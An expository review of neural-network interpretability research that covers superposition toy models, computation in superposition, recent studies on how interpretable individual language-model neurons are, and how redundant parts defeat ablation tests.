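With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives about 64 collisions. With 4,096 neurons, or sixteen for every feature, it still gives about 4. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the formula fitted fairly well. Making the layer as wide as the number of features could in principle remove the need for superposition, but removing these collisions through width alone would take roughly n² neurons. Changing the training might take fewer resources. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature.

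Few developers use this penalty, but a later paper on the work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the related hypothesis that training noise such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random, encourages redundant representations and so leads to polysemantic neurons.

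A more serious objection, which a reader raised under the original post, is that the training data never contained two features at once. If a French text mentions dogs, the two contributions to A cancel and both features seem absent. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this needed testing. If two features each appear independently in 1% of texts, they appear together in only one text in 10,000. The pressure to separate them would be weak but would last throughout training, and the toy experiment can't show whether it would be enough.

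## How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Lecomte and colleagues gave their network at least one neuron for every feature, so its features shared neurons only by accident. A layer with more features than dimensions must either leave some features without a direction or let some directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent can lead to either outcome, depending largely on how rarely the features are active. When overlapping directions give the lower loss, training makes the layer harder to interpret.

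### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix W turns x into a shorter list h of d numbers:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. The model then estimates the original input from h alone:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the inner product of h with each feature's direction, so the model uses the same direction to write a feature and to read it. The biases b are constants that training adjusts along with W. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance, which the researchers set.

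Without the ReLU, the best solution gives the d most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain that representing one more feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds interference, which always cancels out the gain in a linear model. With the ReLU, when only one feature is active, a negative reading of any other feature becomes zero, so negative overlaps add no error. A slightly negative bias removes small positive readings too, though it also shrinks the genuine ones. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs with several active features, which become very rare as the features get sparser.

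The researchers first trained models with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the ReLU model represented only the five most important, just as the linear one did. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model represented more of them, using overlapping directions. The most important features kept dimensions of their own the longest.

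The change is easier to see with two features and one dimension. The obvious solutions are to represent only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time. The trained models' solutions fell into distinct regions with sharp boundaries, much as a direct calculation predicted. Each solution's loss changes smoothly, but the best solution switches abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. The researchers call this switch a phase change. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath later found another solution by exact calculation. If both features are important and usually active, the model may represent them in the same direction, so that each reading is the average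 of the two.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed geometric shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues worked out what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction for feature i, ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. Two features in opposite directions get half a dimension each, and the trained models used such pairs over a wide range of sparsities. Other features clustered at 2/3 (three features forming a triangle in a plane), 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which is like a cube with one face twisted). Several of these shapes also solve a problem from physics, how to place electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. The groups tended to lie at right angles to one another,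 so a feature interfered only with the others in its own group.

Elhage and colleagues thought some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues describe later work that supports this suspicion. A different loss produced one large block of features instead of small shapes, and correlated features produced clusters and cycles. So there is little reason to expect pentagons in a language model, but the trade-off between interference and dropping features seems much more likely to carry over.

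### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle can be worked out by hand. Three features, each either on (1) or off (0), have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two directions is −½, and the biases are zero.

If only the first feature is on, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If the first two are on, each reads 1 − ½ = ½, and the third reads −1, which becomes zero. If all three are on, their directions cancel, and the model can't distinguish this input from one where everything is off. When each feature is on independently with probability p, the possibilities are:

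| Features on | Probability | Readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p)³ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 3p(1 − p)² | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | 3p²(1 − p) | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| Three | p³ | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The expected error is therefore

½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

Without superposition, the network would give two features a dimension each and drop the third. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is its mean, p, which leaves an expected error of p(1 − p). This equals the triangle's expected error when 3p² + 5p − 2 = 0, or p = 1/3. Dropping a feature is better when p is above 1/3, but below that the triangle has the lower error, and its relative advantage grows quickly as p falls. At p = 0.01, the triangle's expected error is about 0.00015, while dropping a feature gives an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much.

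A third arrangement gives one feature its own dimension and puts the other two in opposite directions along the second. It produces an error only when both of the paired features are on, and its expected error is 2p². When p is below 1/3, it is better than dropping a feature but worse than the triangle. At p = 1/3, all three have the same expected error.

The triangle is more accurate but harder to interpret. However you rotate the two axes of the plane, each axis responds to at least two of the three features. A loss that counts only errors is still lower for the triangle at p = 0.01.

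### Thousands of dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions don't need to be arranged so carefully. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about ±1/√d. For d = 4,096, a plausible width for a language model, that is about ±1/64.

Suppose that k features are on and you read one that is off. Each of the k contributes an error of about 1/√d. Since some of the errors are positive and others negative, they partly cancel, and the total grows with √k rather than with k. The interference is therefore about

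√k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

With 40 features on and 4,096 dimensions, this is roughly 0.1, compared with a reading of about 1 for a feature that is on. If the interference follows a bell curve and a later layer treats any reading above ½ as "on", only about one inactive feature in five million will pass by mistake. With 400 features on, the interference rises to about 0.31, and one inactive feature in eighteen passes. (These figures describe typical inputs. Someone who chose the 40 features so that their errors all had the same sign could get a total of 0.6 or more.)

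The rule does not depend on n, the total number of features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d, so a layer is usually limited more by how many features are active at once than by how many it can represent. Arranging the directions more carefully would not help much. According to Shi and colleagues, the average squared overlap between n directions can't be less than (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is very close to 1/d when n is much larger than d.

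Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Their approximation for the interference has the same √(k/d) form when features far outnumber dimensions. In narrow layers, training split the features into two groups, one with substantial directions and one with almost none, although all the features were equally frequent and equally important. Even then, the model represented more features than it had dimensions. Wider layers represented a steadily growing share, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. This critical width grows roughly as

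k × log(n/k)

which comes to about 265 for their 10,000 features, before multiplying by a constant that depends on how much the features vary in strength. Above it, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width about halves the loss. Below it, adding dimensions helps much less, because most of the loss comes from features that the model ignores. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones got directions first, so a rare feature is the likeliest to go unrepresented in a narrow layer.

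### Computing takes more room than storing

The toy model only has to reproduce its input. A layer in a real network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a French text about dogs" from "French" and "dogs". If only a few features are active at once, storing N of them takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing N new ones can take far more room, with a lower bound on the order of √(N log N) neurons.

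The tasks use inputs that are on or off, and each output is the AND of two particular inputs, so it is on only when both are. The proof of the lower bound is a counting argument. Suppose a single network design must be able to compute any ordered list of N such outputs, with only its weights changing between lists. The same N outputs can be ordered in N! ways, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log N. A network with a fixed number of layers of w neurons each has a number of weights proportional to w². If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, w² must be at least on the order of N log N, so a layer of width w can compute at most about w²/log w features. For w = 4,096, that is between one and two million, ignoring constant factors. The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed share of the relevant inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half.

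Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the limit, using about √N log N neurons. In the simplest case, it assigns each output a random set of neurons and sends that output's two inputs to all of them. Each neuron subtracts 1 from what it receives and applies a ReLU, so it gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap a little, but averaging over a whole set keeps the resulting errors small, and a threshold then removes them. The basic construction assumes that at most two inputs are on at once, and the size of the network it needs grows exponentially with that number. Adler and Shavit report that later work found that small networks learned the same routing method through gradient descent.

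Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study the task of computing the AND of every possible pair of m features. One neuron per pair would mean 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of French and dogs, you average the neurons connected to both. Other active features will set off some of these neurons too, but if few features are on, this rarely happens to many of them at once. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, their theorem requires only about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. (Their abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).)

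This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though √m neurons produce about m²/2 outputs, because the limit applies to a design that must handle any list of outputs on request. "All pairs" is a single fixed list, so the weights don't have to record which outputs to compute. You therefore can't infer from such a limit how many features a particular trained network computes.

The hidden factors are also large. For inputs that are not in superposition, Hänni and colleagues need a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of log m. Shi and colleagues calculate that, using base-2 logarithms, this power is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorems show how the requirements grow, but they don't give usable numbers for a layer of a few thousand neurons.

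Errors also build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating computing layers with layers that clean up the interference, which lets a deep network of width w imitate a sparse logic circuit of width about w^1.5. For w = 4,096 that would be around 260,000, again up to logarithmic factors. Such a network would be very hard to read neuron by neuron, because it would be imitating a circuit some sixty times wider than itself.

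Hänni and colleagues also prove that you can read the AND of every pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights, although the layer was never trained to compute anything. So even if you can read "a French text about dogs" from a trained network's activations, the network may not use it.

### Does training find these solutions?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent reaches them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, and found that the features shared neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

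Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun and colleagues had given each input a random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Such directions overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had two jobs, computing the ReLUs and correcting the leakage. In symbols, they had to produce

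ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the leakage. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer did better than computing half the functions. A network that had already trained with the leakage lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without it. They could not reproduce the trained network's full performance from M alone, which is one reason for the "probably" in their title.

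Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on both papers, then helped find a better example. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the leakage and replaced the squared error in the loss with the fourth power of the error. This penalizes a few large errors more heavily relative to many moderate ones. Getting one function wrong by 1 and another right gives a total loss of 1 in either case. Getting both wrong by 0.8 gives 1.28 with squares but 0.82 with fourth powers.

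With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the others. When the loss used the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that learns only half. Each input used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To test whether these sets of neurons identified the inputs, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was the second input's. However, the network's outputs were systematically too small, which limits how much they interfere with one another.

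The same architecture can learn to compute in superposition or not, depending on the loss. Exponents above 2 other than 4 also worked. But language models are trained on neither of these losses, and it is hard to say which case they resemble. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from Adler and Shavit's bounds that models probably face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. That seems reasonable, but Braun's network would have faced the same pressure, and it dropped half its functions without the leakage.

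Evidence from language models is indirect. A network that computes in superposition over many layers should correct small errors, so slightly disturbing its activations should hardly change its output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, but call the evidence weak. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which suggest that large language models correct errors along the directions of particular features.

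### Measuring superposition in real layers

In a toy model you can count the features, because the researchers chose them. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each token. Each token has its own direction in this matrix, and there are usually far more tokens than dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and examined the overlaps between their directions. In Liu and colleagues' version of the toy model, strong superposition makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/width. Across open-weight language models, they found that the loss fell roughly as 1/width^0.91. The match is suggestive, but they did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens.

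For those layers, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate an effective number of features with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 when four entries have equal shares, but only about 1.2 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of dimensions, and a value above 1 counts as superposition. In 100 toy models with reference values to check against, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with those values.

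They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one early MLP layer, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active at some point. The paper's text gives an effective number of 5,600, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or twenty times the number of dimensions. The lower figure would still mean about eleven effective features per dimension. The count fell in the middle layers and rose again in later ones.

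Using the same method, Bereska and colleagues found no superposition in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the networks used all the dimensions they had and then began to fail, without storing more features than dimensions. This is probably because such tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse. The result fits the toy model and suggests that how much superposition a network has depends on its task as well as its size.

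The absolute values of F are much less reliable than comparisons between networks. In one test, when the autoencoder's training put too little weight on sparsity, F kept rising as the dictionary grew, apparently because the autoencoder was splitting single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not to count the features in a layer.

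## How tangled the neurons of large language models are

Toy models show why a network might mix features, but not how much the neurons of a real language model mix them. For years most researchers thought they did so a great deal. Several studies from 2026 found neurons much easier to interpret than that view implied, though critics dispute both the measurements and how much they matter.

### The cat and car neuron

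Much of the standard view comes from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one of its neurons that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. They also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in neurons also used for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. In the last layer, almost no neurons were easy to interpret.

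The neurons of language models looked more tangled. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models. The next year, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, language models wrote explanations of neurons, and about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Results like these helped persuade researchers to study learned dictionaries, such as those of sparse autoencoders, rather than neurons.

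A score of 0 can mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things, or that the rater had poor tools. Cammarata now thinks the tools were a large part of the problem, and has withdrawn the interpretation of both InceptionV1 examples.

### A second look at the image classifier

Cammarata now reads the cat and car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about Cammarata's essay, pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things have the opposite effect. The older method of interpreting a neuron was to generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images tended to include whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected.

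The "dog" neurons in the circuit turned out to respond to things that face the camera squarely and look symmetrical, as both cars and dogs often do. The superposition explanation also requires a later part of the network to recover "car" from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata found none that does and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The neurons in the last layer were hard to interpret, but Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. Later improvements to the design made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In the small ones, a single neuron might respond to cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

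A real network that is short of room can merge related features into a coarser one. The toy models left out this option because Elhage and colleagues fixed the list of features in advance, so a network could only drop some features or overlap them. Cammarata tested whether a real network would still merge features when it had very few neurons. He cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass the layer because that part of the network has no residual stream. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons were interpretable and responded to broader features. One of them detected curves and rings, which had previously taken ten detectors for different angles.

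The result is striking, but perhaps not the hardest test available. The toy model predicts superposition only for sparse features, and curves are common in photographs. A language model has to handle a huge number of things that almost never come up, such as minor historical figures and obscure software, and these are much better candidates for overlapping directions.

Cammarata has another explanation, recursive generalization, for most of the neurons that still look mixed. During training, a neuron starts to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

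A patient person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so the claim needs evidence that training actually took those steps. This is why it matters that Cammarata followed neurons through training, including the least legible ones in the original InceptionV1. Even if you know how "iy" and "do it yourself" came to share a neuron, you still have to look at the text or at the other neurons to tell which of them it is responding to now.

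### Counting jobs

Many current language models use gated neurons, which have two incoming weight vectors, g and u, instead of one. The activation is

a = SiLU(x · g) × (x · u)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to z for a large positive z. The first factor works as a gate. If x · g is 3 and x · u is −2, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.7. A strongly negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream, where a positive one would add it, so the two signs can do different work. Researchers call them the neuron's poles.

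In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

How tangled the neurons appear depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. One neuron in the audits responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Automated rating can also overcount a neuron's jobs. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations were rated as unrelated even though they came just before the word "boat", because the rating tool used only the preceding text. When Cammarata examined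 smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Counting poles separately also hides one kind of mixing. Suppose French text raises a neuron's activation and text about dogs lowers it. Each pole responds to only one feature, so the neuron would pass the audit, even though this is the same arrangement the toy models learned when they put two features in opposite directions. The 90% estimate alone can't show how often this happens.

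Cammarata cares less about the exact percentage than about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for a theory of how networks learn, but an auditor would care about the remainder. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so a remainder of 2–4% is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

### Circuits made of neurons

Months before Cammarata's essay, a study had already shown that neurons could be useful units for tracing what a model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where "like" is the right continuation and "likes" is wrong. The model's score was the amount by which it preferred the correct verb. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the top contributors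 and set all the others to their average activations. They then computed

faithfulness = (score with the circuit only − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the model with nothing by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They did the same calculation with the circuit removed and everything else intact. Ideally that gives zero, because otherwise the rest of the network can do some of the job without the circuit.

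Neurons had seemed to perform poorly in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the activations, unlike the output, have a privileged basis.

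A better way of estimating contributions, called RelP, closed most of the remaining gap. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the given input, so the rest can be treated as linear. It needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the version of the previous method that was tested. With RelP, around 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced the model's choice almost perfectly, and without them the preference almost disappeared. This circuit was about as compact as those made from sparse-autoencoder features.

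Choosing between "like" and "likes" is a simple behaviour, and the researchers knew in advance which contrast to look for. But they also reproduced a two-step task, in which the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons corresponded to individual steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

### Descriptions that predict firing

A circuit could be small and still consist of 200 incomprehensible parts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the individual parts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons of each MLP block are divided into groups called experts and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them.

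For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model had driven it and which later parts had used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some really were polysemantic, and some had minor modes that would be easy to miss, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

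AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text is unrelated to a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the model wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will produce about fifty false alarms for every real case.

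The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could in principle be repaired. In the other, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that was wrong about what the neuron responds to most would be unlikely to produce such text, though it could still be incomplete about weaker or rarer activations.

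### How many neurons matter at once

In one model, the weak activations that are hardest to describe also seem to matter least on average. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2 to begin with, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction.

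In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the same holds elsewhere. They used the 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

In Gemma 3, a dense family from Google, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share falls with size, as a supporter of clean neurons might hope. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold between those two models, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold. The other dense families rise too, though by very different amounts:

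| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

inneratom-ai also found that the original figure flatters the model it came from. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If you count its neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of the active ones rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together is more economical, and then 12% is enough.

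Routing may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will look like a chemistry specialist. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups as within the router's. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The result may not carry over, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token it is.

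These results don't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret. A model might need 286,000 neurons for one token even if every one of them had a sensible label. But the results do weaken the case for ignoring weak activations in dense models such as Qwen3-32B, the source of the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plan to test that estimate directly with a labelling study.

The 286,000 figure and the 200 neurons in the grammar circuit measure different things. A few hundred neurons can determine one choice between two verbs, while preserving all of a large model's predictions takes far more. Someone explaining a known behaviour can hope to do it with a few hundred neurons, but an auditor looking for an unknown disposition doesn't know which few hundred to pick.

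### What a neuron adds

Most of these studies start with what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused instead on what a neuron contributes to the model's output, and used this to reconsider three reasons researchers had given up on neurons.

Neurons fire on unrelated inputs, which can make a neuron look mixed even when it contributes the same thing each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about a password cracker and for another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the evangelist. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

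The John neuron has one output but at least two unrelated uses, so you could not tell from its firing whether the model was processing text about theology or about breaking into an account. You could call the neuron clean if you want to know how it affects the next word, but not if you want to know what the text is about.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A label for what a neuron writes should therefore remain useful well beyond the neuron's own layer. Before this, researchers had also thought that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, which would mean learning a new code for each one.

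The third worry, that facts are spread over many neurons, turned out to be true. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they were still meaningful. This is close to what Olah calls composition. Removing the fact is still a lot of work, even if you know what each neuron represents. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training.

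### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition is real but occurs mostly outside the MLP neurons. Linsefors expects a typical transformer to store extra features along nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream instead. The claim covers well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress its features.

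Superposition is harder to avoid in the residual stream, as the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B show. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, each with its own output vector, but the stream has only 4,096 dimensions. The output vectors of a single layer therefore can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has exactly one function. All 32 layers write to the same stream, so there are 112 neurons for every dimension.

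Linsefors gives three other reasons. Superposition in the neurons as well as the stream would cause too much interference. A network could correct the errors, as in the constructions by Hänni and colleagues, but this probably wouldn't be worth it. There is also some evidence from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It finds fewer MLP components in use than there are neurons, but a block computing more features than it had neurons would presumably need more components than neurons.

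Linsefors's position would help explain several of the findings. If neurons are clean and the stream is crowded, it makes sense that Arora and colleagues found circuits 100 times smaller when they used activations instead of block outputs, because the outputs are already in the stream's coordinates. The position could also explain why weak activations are harder to describe. A neuron reads from a crowded stream, so unrelated features will often activate it slightly, and some of its weak activations may be only this interference. Legible neurons would also be consistent with the toy models, whose hidden layer is more like the stream than like a layer of neurons because no nonlinear function acts on its axes.

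Even the estimate by Bereska and colleagues of about eleven effective features per dimension in an early layer of Pythia-70M looks less damaging on this view. That estimate is relative to the 512 dimensions of the model's residual stream, but each MLP block has 2,048 neurons. Dividing their lower count of 5,600 features by 2,048 gives 2.7 per neuron, which is still more than one, though the absolute count was the least reliable part of their method.

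The toy experiments on computation in superposition don't settle the matter. The doubts raised by Bhagat and colleagues fit Linsefors's view, but the later result of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim does not. Linsefors also considers an obvious objection, that a model can know more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's third finding suggests an answer, since a limited number of neurons with clear meanings can combine in an enormous number of ways.

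This would help anyone trying to interpret a model, because they could use the neurons as a natural set of parts without first training a dictionary. But everything that passes between layers would still travel through a channel in which directions overlap.

### Labels and explanations

The sharpest critics of this work accept that many neurons can be labelled but question what the labels achieve. *MIT Technology Review* collected several reactions to Cammarata's essay, which a newsroomamerica.com article of October 2026 summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the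 essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be about right because they measure different things. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights, in three vectors of 4,096. "Responds to Colorado" is a helpful summary of those weights, but it leaves out nearly everything about how strongly the neuron responds, what else slightly activates it and how its output affects later neurons. Together, those details might or might not matter. ARC's partial account of its 432-weight network was too rough to give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

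In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than you could by reading the prompt. Most of the published evidence fails this test. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predict when a neuron will fire, and the circuits of Arora and colleagues explain a choice that you could have predicted by reading the sentence. Neither yet predicts anything surprising about what a large model will do in a complicated situation. Testingthewaters also points out that Goodfire's results depend on which texts the researchers tried.

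Cammarata conceded to *MIT Technology Review* that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The evidence for legible individual neurons is now fairly strong, at least for their strong activations, but the evidence that you can understand a model by reading its neurons one at a time is much weaker.

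## Computation spread over many interchangeable parts

Even if every neuron in a model had one clear and correct label, you couldn't tell from the labels which parts a particular answer depends on. Researchers usually test this by removing a part, which they call ablation, but the test can fail when several parts can do the same job.

### Two parts that each suffice

Take a tiny network that should output 1 when a text is in French. Let x be 1 for French and 0 otherwise. Part A outputs x, part B outputs ReLU(x − 2A), and the network's output is A + B. On a French text, the possibilities are:

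| Removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the redundant code for French, removing either part alone has no effect. With five such parts, you would have to remove all five at once to see an effect.

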